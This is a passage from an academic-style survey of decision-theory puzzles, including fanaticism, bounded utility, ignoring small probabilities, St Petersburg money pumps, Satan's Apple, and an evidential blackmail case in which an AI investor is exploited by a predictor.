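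Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, agrees that this is strange, but shows that the general principle behind the argument cannot be right if only the number of happy lives matters. The principle is that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Russell considers three gambles over numbers of lives, W, X and Y, each with infinite expected value. W is better than both X and Y because it gives one more life at every level of luck. But Russell ties X and Y to the same coin tosses so that X nearby and Y far away always add up to two copies of W. By the principle, swapping one W for X makes things worse, and swapping the other W for Y makes them worse again. Yet the total number of lives stays the same however the coins land.

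One can restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The restricted version is consistent and, with a few further assumptions, still leads to fanaticism. Russell worries that it has no obvious motivation of its own. If we believe it because distant events are irrelevant, we have equal reason to believe the general principle, which fails.

Wilkinson's argument, the other one, concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. If fanaticism is false, some risky gamble is no better than a safe one, yet stochastically dominates it once the agent factors in enough uncertainty about how much value the past contained. So while she is ignorant of the Indus Valley, she should prefer the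 risky gamble. But she also knows that she would lose that preference whatever she discovered, because a known amount of past value is the same whichever gamble she takes. Wilkinson finds this far more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell replies that fanatics have the same problem. Their view allows a gamble to be better than each of its possible outcomes. If two such gambles are independent and alike except that one has slightly higher prizes, that one is better. But whatever prize it yields will be worse than still having the other gamble to come. So the fanatic, too, has a preference that she knows she would drop whatever she learned about the better gamble's result. The premises of Wilkinson's argument are inconsistent with one another. As before, a weaker principle survives, this time limited to questions with finitely many answers. Together with several other assumptions, it implies fanaticism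 about gains or about losses.

Russell calls the situation unstable and declines to say whether fanaticism is true. Someone might think this is the right response to these two arguments, but it gives the devil's customer no advice. Beckstead and Thomas offer a different consideration, which would make her reckless even if she thought timidity more likely to be correct.

Suppose she is unsure which theory of value is true, and deals with this doubt by maximising expected utility, as she would with any other. Suppose also that when all the theories she takes seriously agree that A is at least as good as B, she does not prefer B, and that she strictly prefers A if at least one of them ranks it higher. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, her own utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

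u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

All the weights are positive, so if even one of these functions is unbounded, the sum is unbounded too, however small that function's weight. Beckstead and Thomas think this may be a reason to reject this treatment of moral doubt rather than to be reckless. A person could instead act on whichever theory she finds most probable, and then a slight suspicion that value is unbounded would not affect her choices.

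### Life near the bound

A bounded utility function stops the trades because it is nearly flat for very long lives, but it is just as flat when a trade adds no risk. Suppose the agent who scores a life of n years at n/(n + 100) has the 80% chance of 10^(10^10) years with which Omega's buyer began. The utility of that life is only about 10^−9,999,999,998 below the maximum, so she won't pay a penny for 10^(10^(10^10)) years at the same odds unless a penny is worth even less to her than that. She refuses because she considers the longer life hardly any better, not because she is cautious, since the odds haven't changed.

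Someone might believe this about their own life, perhaps because they would eventually get bored. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical, and they think the view is much less plausible for other goods. Saving a life seems equally important however many others one has saved. Bounds on badness seem even less plausible, since another year of misery seems no less bad after many others.

They also point out that a bounded agent can be extremely cautious even when the odds are ordinary. Suppose the value of 10^10 years of happy life is very close to her bound, and she must choose between two coin tosses. On the first, heads brings 10^10 happy years and tails an hour of misery. On the second, heads brings 10^80 happy years and tails an hour and one second of misery. She picks the first, giving up a 50% chance of multiplying her happy years by 10^70 to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

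Another objection applies to all timid theories. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Someone timid about lives saved might think this no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Engineers offer to modify the machine so that it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, which looks like a great improvement. They then offer to raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If the timid agent doesn't think this better than the original machine, then, unless his ranking is non-transitive, he must object to one of the changes. He would then be turning down a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people to avoid a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer.

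Bounding utility doesn't stop an agent from betting on unlikely possibilities either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that the past was equally good. Its inhabitants can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory on which earlier generations suffered terribly and hid the evidence. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. Another would benefit a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If history went well, the world is already close to the bound, so the first policy adds almost no utility. An agent with bounded utility may therefore choose the second. Kosonen (2022) argues in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that if the value of an outcome is the sum of what it contains for each person, bounded theories sometimes favour gambles that are worse for some people and better for no one.

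*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) objects that bounded agents differ less from fanatics than they appear to. Philosophers usually compare a sure thing with a tiny chance of something enormous. In practice, people more often choose whether to make a small change to a probability that is already substantial. A voter's candidate might win anyway, and one vote makes this slightly more likely. Suppose the agent who scores a life of n years at n/(n + 100) has a 10^−30 chance of dying today, and will otherwise live 10^80 years. She can either remove that chance or receive an extra century in either case. The century adds almost nothing to the long life's score and brings the short life's score only halfway to the bound. So she removes the chance of dying today, just as someone who counted years would.

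### Leaving out the small probabilities

Another way to refuse the final ticket is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed something like this in a letter of 1714, and Monton and Nicholas Smith have revived it. Smith argues that real agents can't calculate with unlimited precision, so any rule for them must tolerate small errors. Since everyone may ignore outcomes with probability zero, he concludes that real agents may also ignore those with probabilities close to zero.

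Wilkinson objects that the argument can be repeated. If the rule "ignore anything below ε" must also tolerate small errors, then we may ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith prefers a threshold that varies with the gamble and, when there are finitely many outcomes, lies below the probability of the least likely one. This avoids the regress only by making an exception to tolerance, and it is compatible with fanaticism, so it does not block the devil's offers.

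A more basic defect of a fixed threshold is that its verdict depends on how finely one describes the possible outcomes. Suppose an agent ignores everything less likely than one in a million and has a 50% chance of ten happy years. If she treats "ten happy years" as a single outcome, its probability is far above the threshold. But those years could go in ten million slightly different ways, each with a probability of one in 20 million. If she treats each of these as a separate outcome, she ignores them all and gives no value to her 50% chance of ten happy years.

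Beckstead and Thomas fix this with a rule much like the LessWrong commenter's, which ignored the best 5% of what might happen. The agent sets aside both the best and the worst results, each up to a small total probability ε, and considers them only to break ties, so her choice no longer depends on how finely she divides the outcomes.

This rule stops the devil's trades, but very late. If ε is 0.00001 and the agent values all years equally, she makes about 11,500 trades and finishes with a ticket that has roughly one chance in 100,000 of working. A higher threshold would stop her sooner, but she would then also ignore risks that most people insure against. Her preferences also become very odd around the threshold, where she prefers one extra life at a probability just above it to 10^80 extra lives at a probability just below it, even if the probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a percent.

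Discounters can also lose money. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) shows that ignoring small probabilities violates the independence and continuity axioms, and that each violation exposes the agent to a money pump. To see the independence violation, suppose an agent ignores any chance below 1 in 1,000 and otherwise maximises expected dollars. She has a 1-in-10 chance of winning $100 in a draw. If she wins, a dealer will offer to swap the $100 for a 1-in-500 chance of $1 million.

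If she won the draw, she would accept the swap, because she would then value it at $2,000. Before the draw, though, a plan to accept gives her a 1-in-5,000 chance of the million, which she ignores, while a plan to decline gives her a 1-in-10 chance of $100, which she values at $10. So she pays the dealer $5 now to promise never to offer the swap. She could have had the same result for free by declining it later, just as the job candidate in *Money-Pump Arguments* could have kept her contract.

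She could avoid the payment by applying her rule to a whole plan, the repair already proposed for the commenter's rule. But then, if she won, she would have to refuse a swap she valued at twenty times what she was holding. Kosonen considers ways of escaping the money pumps and concludes that the one based on independence undermines the case for discounting. Much of that discussion also applies to other theories that violate independence.

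### Preferring in a circle

Someone who dislikes every kind of long-shot reasoning might go further and ignore small differences in probability as well as small probabilities. Tarsney shows that this leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent always prefers a sure extra year of life to any change that affects only one case in 1,000. There are 1,000 equally likely cases, and she starts with 1,001 more years of life in each.

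She can now add a year in every case if she gives up 1,001 years in the first case. By her rule, this is an improvement. She then makes the same trade for the second case, and so on until she has made it once for each case. In total she has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001 in every case. She will live exactly 1,000 more years, so 1,000 supposed improvements have left her with one year less for certain. She must prefer the gamble she started with, so her preferences go in a circle.

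The third answer to the devil is to accept circular preferences, like those of the buyer who lost two cents to Omega's salesman. This fits the intuitions about the case better than recklessness or timidity does, but it allows the same money pump. If the devil's customer will pay a penny for each of the 50,000 trades and another penny to get her original ticket back, she ends up with the ticket she started with and $500.01 less.

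Beckstead and Thomas do not favour denying transitivity, though they allow that their objections to the other two answers might reasonably make someone more confident in it. Larry Temkin has defended it at length. Tarsney notes that some of these cycles are too long to exploit in practice. An agent who ignored only differences below 10^−15 might have no cycle with fewer than 10^15 steps. The devil's cycle has only 50,001 steps, far too few to give that protection.

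There is a milder way to deny transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas's definition requires only that the last ticket be *not better* than the first. If the customer also thinks it no worse, she has no reason to pay to go back. Tarsney prefers instead to give up the assumption that a rational agent can compare every pair of gambles. On this view, an agent may begin with no preference between most of the gambles in the 1,000-case example, though she prefers 1,001 years for sure to 1,000 years for sure. She treats each choice she makes as settling her preference from then on. She can accept 999 of the changes but must refuse the last, because by then her own choices commit her to ranking her current gamble above the one on offer.

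This only just saves her from a sure loss. In 999 cases out of 1,000, she has 999 years instead of 1,001, and in the remaining case she has 2,000. Tarsney admits that going this far might be unreasonable, but doesn't think it's obviously irrational.

### Putting immortality first

The last proposal is to rank outcomes in tiers, which philosophers call a lexical ranking. The agent first compares her chances of living forever, and looks at finite lifespans only if those chances are equal. This works like giving a long and happy life infinite utility, except that only an endless life is in the top tier. If Omega's buyer had started with an 80% chance of living forever, she would have refused the first trade.

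But she started with a finite life, and Omega offers her only longer finite lives. If her options all give the same chance of immortality, or none, the top tier doesn't affect her choice. She must compare the finite lives by some other rule, which will be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A bound on the value of finite lives would stop the trades, and she could adopt one without ranking immortality first. The two are compatible, though. Tarsney notes that the arguments against unbounded utility that rely on infinite expected values allow a ranking in tiers, provided that utility is bounded within each tier.

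Where immortality is possible, the ranking makes her more extreme than an ordinary fanatic, who demands a bigger finite prize when the odds get worse. She prefers any chance of living forever to any finite life for sure, like the patient who would have the operation at any odds. She also prefers a 50.0001% chance of immortality with immediate death otherwise to a 50% chance of immortality with 10^80 happy years otherwise. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession, and it violates the continuity axiom.

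They also show that reckless agents already have the basic form of it. Take any finite life x and any chance p above zero. A reckless agent prefers a chance p of some longer finite life y to x for sure. Living forever is better than y, so a chance p of living forever is at least as good as a chance p of y, and she therefore prefers it to x. So a reckless agent who adopts the lexical ranking to escape long-shot gambles keeps the preference she was trying to lose, while a timid agent who adopts it acquires that preference.

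In everyday life this might change people's reasons more than their actions. The main reason not to smoke would be that someone might discover how to live forever, and a smoker is more likely to die first. The suffering from lung cancer would hardly count. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is nearly certain that no infinite good is possible. It can spend its resources on building a finite utopia or on looking for an infinite good. If its members are obsessed with infinity, they will probably put nearly everything into the search and continue until they are completely certain it will fail.

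## The St Petersburg gamble and offers that never end

The consistent buyer in *The Lifespan Dilemma* can take all 2.3 billion trades without guaranteeing herself a loss, because she always keeps some chance of the prize. To make an agent with unbounded utility lose for certain, an exploiter needs either a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes or an endless series of offers.

### A gamble worth more than any of its prizes

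In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and $2^n on the nth. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so each adds a dollar to the expected winnings:

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

This sum grows without limit, although the player wins $8 or less seven times out of eight and has only one chance in 512 of winning more than $1,000.

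The gamble needs different prizes for an agent who doesn't value every dollar equally. But if her utility is unbounded, someone can design a version whose prizes are worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on units of utility to her.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, ask what a ticket for this gamble is worth to Lin, who values every dollar equally. A shorter game that paid nothing unless heads came up within the first n tosses would be worth exactly $n to her. The full game never pays less and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than $n, for every n. But it isn't worth an infinite amount of money, since it always pays a finite sum. If Lin had something better than every finite sum (Russell and Isaacs suggest true love), she would be foolish to swap it for a ticket. So whatever she bids is either too little or too much. Giving the ticket an infinite utility doesn't help, because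 any infinite utility would also be too high.

### Paying to swap tickets

Suppose Lin plays and wins $16. A dealer offers her a fresh ticket in exchange for her winnings and another $100. The new ticket is worth more than $116 to her, so she accepts. She would have accepted the offer no matter how much she had won, so the dealer knows before the first toss that she will pay. She now has a ticket just like her first one and $100 less, and once she has played it he can make the same offer again.

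Lin could object that she hasn't lost for certain, since the second ticket might pay a million dollars where the first paid $16. Russell and Isaacs give an example that avoids this objection. Lin holds ticket A, which she hasn't played. A stranger in Long Beach offers to trade her ticket B, which depends on a different coin, and to add $100. The round trip costs $50, so she would come out $50 ahead, and she goes. On his porch she reads that B has paid $16. Trading would now bring her $116, but she values A at more than that, so she goes home with A and $50 less. The same would have happened whatever B had paid.

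If Lin looks ahead, she will stay at home. But as with Gustafsson's job candidate, the exploiter can change the offers to catch someone who looks ahead. This time the stranger is coming to her, and she can pay $50 to avoid the meeting. If they meet, he will tell her what A has paid and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. She knows that she would accept, whatever A had paid, and would end up with B minus $100. Before the meeting, she prefers A minus $50 to that, so she pays to avoid him, although she could have met him, refused the trade and kept A for free.

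Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a pump in which the buyer learns nothing between trades. It uses two lottery tickets with linked values. If A is worth $1, B is worth $2. If A is worth more than $1, B has a 3/7 chance of being worth twice as much and a 4/7 chance of being worth half as much, so on average B is worth 8/7 as much as A. The same is true with A and B reversed. A buyer who holds A reasons that B is better whatever A is worth, and pays a cent to swap. He then reasons that A is better whatever B is worth, and pays another cent to swap back.

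### Which principle fails

Leonard Savage's sure thing principle is part of the standard theory of rational choice. If you would prefer B to A on learning that it will rain tomorrow, and also on learning that it won't, you should prefer B now. Russell and Isaacs extend this to questions with infinitely many possible answers. Their Countable Sure Thing Principle says that if B is at least as good as A given every answer, and better given at least one, then B is better than A. Lin violates this principle. She prefers B given any result for ticket A, and she prefers A given any result for ticket B, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

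A defender of unbounded utility might keep Savage's version and drop the extension. Russell and Isaacs reply that the main arguments for Savage's version support the extension equally well. Agents who violate either can end up following a plan that was sure to turn out worse than another they could have followed. They will also pay to avoid free information and ignore advice from a friend who shares their goals and knows more than they do. Questions with infinitely many answers are ordinary, since nobody has a finite list of what they might see out of the window.

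Christiano, in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assuming that the agent has a utility function, or even that her preferences are complete or transitive. He makes three assumptions:

- She never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last.
- If she replaces every part of a gamble with something better, the whole gamble gets better.

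The outcomes are death today, which is the baseline, and lives L1, L2, L3 and so on. "More than twice as good" means that she would rather have a coin toss between L2 and death today than L1 for sure, and the same holds for each later pair. One gamble over these outcomes gives her a ½ chance of death today, a ¼ chance of L1, a ⅛ chance of L2, a 1/16 chance of L3, and so on.

Suppose we replace death today with a coin toss between death today and L1, replace L1 with a coin toss between death today and L2, replace L2 with a coin toss between death today and L3, and so on. Each replacement is an improvement. The new chance of L1 is half the old ½ chance of death today, which is ¼, as before. The new chance of L2 is half the old ¼ chance of L1, which is ⅛, as before. The later lives also keep their old chances, and the remaining ½ goes to death today. Since the improved gamble is the same as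 the one she started with, she must prefer that gamble to itself.

The trouble is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. For example, suppose a gamble has prizes worth +1, −3, +9, −27, ..., with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, .... The prizes contribute +0.5, −0.75, +1.125, −1.6875, ... to its expected value. If we group these contributions in pairs from the beginning, every pair is negative, and the gamble looks worse than nothing. If we leave the first on its own and pair up the rest, every group is positive, and the gamble looks better than nothing. To avoid the contradiction, an agent has to reject a very basic principle, such as that a random choice among gambles that are all worse than nothing is itself worse than nothing.

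Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to reject unbounded utilities. He suggests that anyone who can't do that consider no longer using probabilities to describe uncertainty, which shows that he thinks they have few good options.

Russell and Isaacs draw a slightly different line. They prove that an agent with complete and transitive preferences can satisfy an equivalent of their principle only if there is no endless series of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last. This rules out ordinary unbounded utility, but it allows some things to be infinitely better than others. Goods can come in tiers, as when someone puts immortality above any finite life, provided that value is bounded within each tier and there is a highest tier, though there need not be a lowest. An agent can care infinitely more about today's happiness than about tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's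 than about the next day's, and so on forever, but she cannot have the reverse priorities.

They find this result surprising and aren't sure they believe it. The philosopher Vann McGee objects that a bounded agent must at some point be willing to give up a thousand years of bliss in the far future for a Snickers bar today. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who, for any chance above zero, prefers that chance of enough extra years to a sure dollar. Russell and Isaacs think Methuselah's preferences seem fine, but he would pay for swaps just as Lin does.

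### McGee's bets

McGee nevertheless gave a well-known argument that unbounded utility leads to a sure loss, in *An Airtight Dutch Book* (1999). None of the bets in it has an infinite expected value. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and offers the agent an endless list of bets on when that will happen. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, gives a version that begins like this:

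| Bet | Agent loses | Agent wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 if toss 1 is heads | £3 if toss 1 is tails | £1 |
| 2 | £4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | £12 if it is on toss 2 | £1 |
| 3 | £12 if the first tails is on toss 2 | £32 if it is on toss 3 | £1 |
| 4 | £32 if the first tails is on toss 3 | £80 if it is on toss 4 | £1 |

Every bet is favourable, but an agent who takes them all loses £1 whatever happens. For example, if the first tails is on toss 3, she loses £1 on bet 1, wins £32 on bet 3 and loses £32 on bet 4.

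Together, the first n bets amount to paying £1 for a 1-in-2^n chance of £(n + 1) × 2^n. Ten bets give her one chance in 1,024 of £11,264, and twenty give her about one chance in a million of £22 million. Each new bet moves the prize to a less likely outcome and more than doubles it, much as Omega's trades do. If she takes every bet, no outcome is left in which she wins the prize, so she pays £1 and gets nothing back.

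The argument assumes that the stakes can grow without limit, that someone can make infinitely many bets, and that an agent who finds each bet favourable is committed to the whole package. Lopez-Wild blames the unlimited stakes. The first n bets together are worth £n, but the whole package is worth −£1, so its value is not the limit of the values of the first n bets as n grows. This can't happen if the agent's total winnings and losses never exceed some fixed sum at any stage.

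Arntzenius and colleagues reject the commitment to the package. They point out that infinitely many people can all gain from nothing, even without chance. Suppose infinitely many friends stand in a line, numbered from 0, and each friend n hands $n to friend n − 1. Everyone is now a dollar richer. They also divide up bets like McGee's among infinitely many people, so that each risks no more than a dollar and could win more than two. Each person's bet is favourable, even if their utilities are bounded, yet the bookmaker makes a sure profit. On this view, McGee has shown that infinitely many good deals can add up to a bad one, but not that it is irrational to value money or life without limit.

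### Omega without a last offer

Suppose that Omega's salesman never runs out of offers, and makes each one in half the time of the one before, so that he can make infinitely many before the hour is up. After n trades, the buyer's expected utility is

0.8 × 0.999999^n × u(her lifespan after n trades)

Each trade increases this number, provided that Omega promises enough, so every plan to stop is worse than a plan to stop one trade later. But if she makes the better choice at every step, she never stops, and her chance of surviving the hour falls to zero, which is worse than stopping after any number of trades.

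A simpler case is a repeated double-or-nothing bet. Each day, an agent can stake everything she has on a 51% chance of doubling its value to her. Each bet raises her expected utility by 2%. After ten bets, she has about one chance in 840 of having anything left. After a hundred, the chance is less than 1 in 10^29, though her expected utility is about seven times its starting level.

If she always accepts, she will lose everything with probability 1, after about two bets on average. Unlike Omega's buyer, she finds out the result of each bet before the next, so the exploiter only has to be willing to continue for as long as she keeps winning, and doesn't have to fit infinitely many offers into an hour.

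### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues use the story of Satan's Apple to explain what goes wrong in such cases. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) supposes that the first piece is half the apple and is worth ½ to Eve, the second is worth ¼, the third ⅛, and so on, while expulsion lowers her utility by 10. Whatever else she takes, she is better off taking any particular piece, because one piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. But if she takes them all, she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas taking only the first ten gives her about 0.999. Her utility already stays between −10 and 1, so bounding it further would not help her.

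Suppose first that she has to decide about all the pieces at once. If she had only finitely many combinations to choose from, one of them would be best, and it would have to include any piece that improves every combination it is added to. With infinitely many pieces, no combination is best, so this reasoning fails. Arntzenius and colleagues say she should compare whole combinations and take some very large finite number of pieces.

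If Satan offers the pieces one at a time, it matters whether Eve can bind herself, meaning irrevocably commit to future choices. If she can, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she can only make a plan, then after the millionth piece she will still do better by taking the next one. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she is sure her present choice won't influence her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece and get herself expelled.

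They make this easier to accept by imagining infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he serves Eve best by taking piece 37, and the same goes for every other adviser. The advisers are perfectly rational, but they can't coordinate. On this view, such cases harm only agents who can't bind themselves, and the harm comes from lacking that ability, not from irrationality. By the same reasoning, Omega's buyer could commit herself in advance to a finite number of trades, and if she couldn't, that would be bad luck and not foolishness on her part.

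The binding has to be extremely reliable. Suppose Eve resolves to refuse every piece, but each time has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in. Then, with probability 1, she will give in infinitely often over infinitely many offers.

The argument also depends on causal decision theory, which Arntzenius and colleagues accept. If adviser 37 thinks much as the others do, his refusing a piece is evidence that they will refuse theirs, and under evidential decision theory this is a reason to refuse. An agent who used policy selection would choose among complete plans at the start, so she would not need to bind herself. But policy selection means following the best plan, and here there isn't one, so she would need another rule for settling on a plan that is good enough.

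Meacham doubts that an agent's inability to bind herself excuses a decision theory. He compares this defence with an earlier one, that causal decision theory's awkward results don't count if they disappear once the agent can randomise her choice unpredictably. Most people have no device for doing this, and giving them one changes the problem. Meacham thinks the appeal to binding has similar faults. We want a theory to tell us what to do when we can't bind ourselves, because we often can't.

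The defence also helps evidential decision theory more than causal decision theory. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, an evidential agent who can bind herself will commit to taking one box before she sees them, and she will probably get the million. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, a causal agent has no reason to commit, because committing can't affect what is in the box.

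### Finite offers, bounds and picking a number

One reply to all these cases is that nobody faces infinitely many offers or has unlimited money to bet with. This answers McGee's bets and the endless version of the Lifespan Dilemma. If there is a last offer, the agent can take every trade and still have a tiny chance of the prize. But the reply doesn't cover Lin's case, because she loses her $50 after at most two decisions and the only infinity is in the range of possible prizes.

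She might reply that no one could provide those prizes. Christiano points out that an agent who takes unbounded utilities seriously should give some probability to encountering a St Petersburg gamble. Every option she has will then have infinite expected utility. Commenters on his post suggested considering only gambles with finitely many outcomes, but he doubts that this is workable. If a child may one day face any of infinitely many decisions, her parents are already choosing among gambles with infinitely many outcomes when they decide how to raise her.

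Bounded utility blocks the exchange pump. Suppose an agent assigns $x a utility of x/(x + 100). The St Petersburg gamble then has an expected utility of about 0.062 for her, the same as $6.57 for sure. She would swap winnings of $2 or $4 for a fresh ticket at no extra charge, but she would keep anything larger, so no dealer can count on her to swap.

A bound on utility doesn't remove every problem with endless offers, as Eve's case shows. Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* gives another example. Someone whose utility can never exceed $1 has 50 cents and can exchange it for 75 cents tomorrow, then exchange that for 87.5 cents the day after, and so on. If she always accepts, she never spends anything. A commenter, Neel Krishnaswami, replied that this won't work on an agent who also discounts the future, because she will demand some minimum payment for each delay, and eventually the exploiter won't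 be able to offer that much without exceeding the bound.

Yudkowsky responds to McGee by accepting that there is no best option. Asking how many of the bets to take is like asking for the largest whole number, so he would choose a large number, such as 3^^^3, and take that many bets. Arntzenius and colleagues say much the same about someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If her utility is bounded, she can get very close to the maximum by choosing a large number of years. If it is unbounded, no choice is close to the maximum, and decision theory implies only that two years are better than one, three are better than two, and so on.

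This reply can't help Lin, because it excuses an agent only when every plan is beaten by another. Russell and Isaacs point out that in her case, going to Long Beach and keeping A was sure to turn out worse than staying at home, and no plan was sure to turn out better than staying at home. The reply does give Omega's buyer a way to avoid certain death. If she can bind herself, she may stop after any finite number of trades. One more trade would have been better, but that is true of every stopping point, so it is no special objection to her choice. But the theory still ranks later stopping points above earlier ones. If she follows Yudkowsky's example and chooses a number as large as 3^^^3, her chance of surviving the hour is above zero but far smaller than the 1 in 10^1000 that made the finite chain look absurd.

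## Evidential blackmail: paying for good news about a fact already settled

The agents in the Lifespan Dilemma and the St Petersburg cases got into trouble because of what they valued. In the blackmail cases, the stakes are ordinary sums of money, and an agent loses because of how it works out what would happen if it paid. Agents that follow evidential decision theory lose in Evidential Blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein.

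An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. There are rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and it sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force him to resign and cost it $150 million. A researcher known for her honesty has the system's source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond. She finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends the system a message asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of these statements is true:

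- There is no scandal, and the system will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the system will not pay.

The message explains this rule without revealing which statement is true.

An evidential agent asks which response would be better news. If it pays, the first statement must be true, so there is no scandal and it loses only the $100 million. If it refuses, the second must be true, so there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

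### Before the message and after it

The researcher knows that an evidential agent will pay, so she writes to it whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. An agent that would refuse hears from her only if there is a scandal.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Gets the message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
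| Refuser | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The payer loses an average of $100.2 million (0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150), and the refuser loses an average of $0.6 million (0.004 × 150). Both lose $150 million if there is a scandal, but only the payer loses $100 million if there isn't.

Once the message has arrived, the 0.4% chance of a scandal no longer affects the evidential agent's decision. The agent compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and would do the same if the chance had been one in a billion. It would also pay any sum below $150 million, so the researcher could ask for $149 million and turn a 1-in-250 risk of losing $150 million into a certainty of losing at least $149 million.

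Before the letter arrived, the agent would not have approved of paying. *XOR Blackmail* (Melas Kyriazi, 2023) works through a version with smaller numbers, in which a disaster costing 100 has a 10% chance of happening and the demand is for 10. Before any letter arrives, a payer's expected loss is 19 and a refuser's is 10. Given the letter, a payer loses 10 and a refuser loses 100. An evidential agent uses conditional probabilities like those behind all four figures, so it prefers to be a refuser before it opens the letter and a payer afterwards. In the original case, it would pay up to $99.6 million in advance to bind itself to refuse.

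### Termites

Most later discussion uses a domestic version, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) calls XOR Blackmail. XOR means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay.

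Yudkowsky objects to the name because "blackmail" usually means threatening to do some harm unless the victim pays. This predictor threatens nothing, since he didn't put the termites there and won't bring any if she refuses. He sells good news, and the news is true only because he picks customers for whom it is true. An agent that sensibly ignores him might still have reason to give in to a real threat.

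Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares do too, for simplicity, but note that a fallible one would also work. How reliable the predictor has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose the predictor is equally accurate whether or not the rumour is true. If the homeowner gives the rumour a 1% chance, a predictor who is right 52% of the time is good enough, because he asks for only a thousandth of the damage. The researcher in the original case has to be right about 99.8% of the time. If she were less accurate, an agent that refused could reasonably hope that she had wrongly expected it to pay and that there was no scandal.

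### Three ways of refusing

Causal agents refuse because paying can't affect whether there is a scandal. Suppose a causal agent has received the message and assigns probability s to a scandal. Its expected loss in millions is 100 + 150s if it pays and 150s if it refuses. Refusing is better by 100 million whatever s is, even if the agent is sure there is a scandal.

Functional agents also refuse, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference by asking each kind of agent, after it has refused and found termites, what would have happened if it had paid. The causal agent answers that it would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. This answer imagines that a predictor who never makes mistakes has made one. The functional agent answers that it would have had termites but no letter, since the predictor would have foreseen the payment.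 It sees that its decision procedure affects when letters arrive but not whether there are termites, so paying would be a waste of money. Yudkowsky and Soares think the causal agent is right to refuse here, but that its kind of reasoning fails in other cases.

An evidentialist agent that selects policies in advance also refuses. Before any message arrives, it compares a plan to pay if the message comes with a plan to refuse. At that point, its choice of plan tells it nothing about the scandal. The plan to pay loses $100.2 million on average and the plan to refuse loses $0.6 million, so it adopts the plan to refuse. The agent still treats its choices as evidence, but it avoids the larger loss because it keeps to its plan instead of recalculating when the message arrives.

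Refusers even benefit from the arrangement, because they receive the letter only if they have termites. It gives them a free, reliable warning, and they can call an exterminator the same day. A payer can infer termites only from not receiving a letter.

An ordinary evidential agent may also be able to refuse if the researcher makes her prediction by simulating it. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, points out that the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated, because a simulation that knew it was one would be useless for prediction. This makes its reasoning more like policy selection. Suppose the researcher always shows the message to a simulation first. Some version of the agent will then read the message whether or not there is a scandal, so the agent could reasonably leave the probability of a scandal at 0.4%. If it cares only about the real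 agent's money, it expects to lose $100.2 million by paying and $0.6 million by refusing, as it did in advance. But if the researcher makes her prediction without running a simulation that the agent could be, the agent knows it is real and pays.

### Why self-knowledge does not help

In the smoking lesion problem, defenders of EDT could say that the smoker had already learned the bad news from her craving. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the craving. It comes from Ellery Eells, and it assumes that the lesion influences her choice only through beliefs and desires she can notice before she acts.

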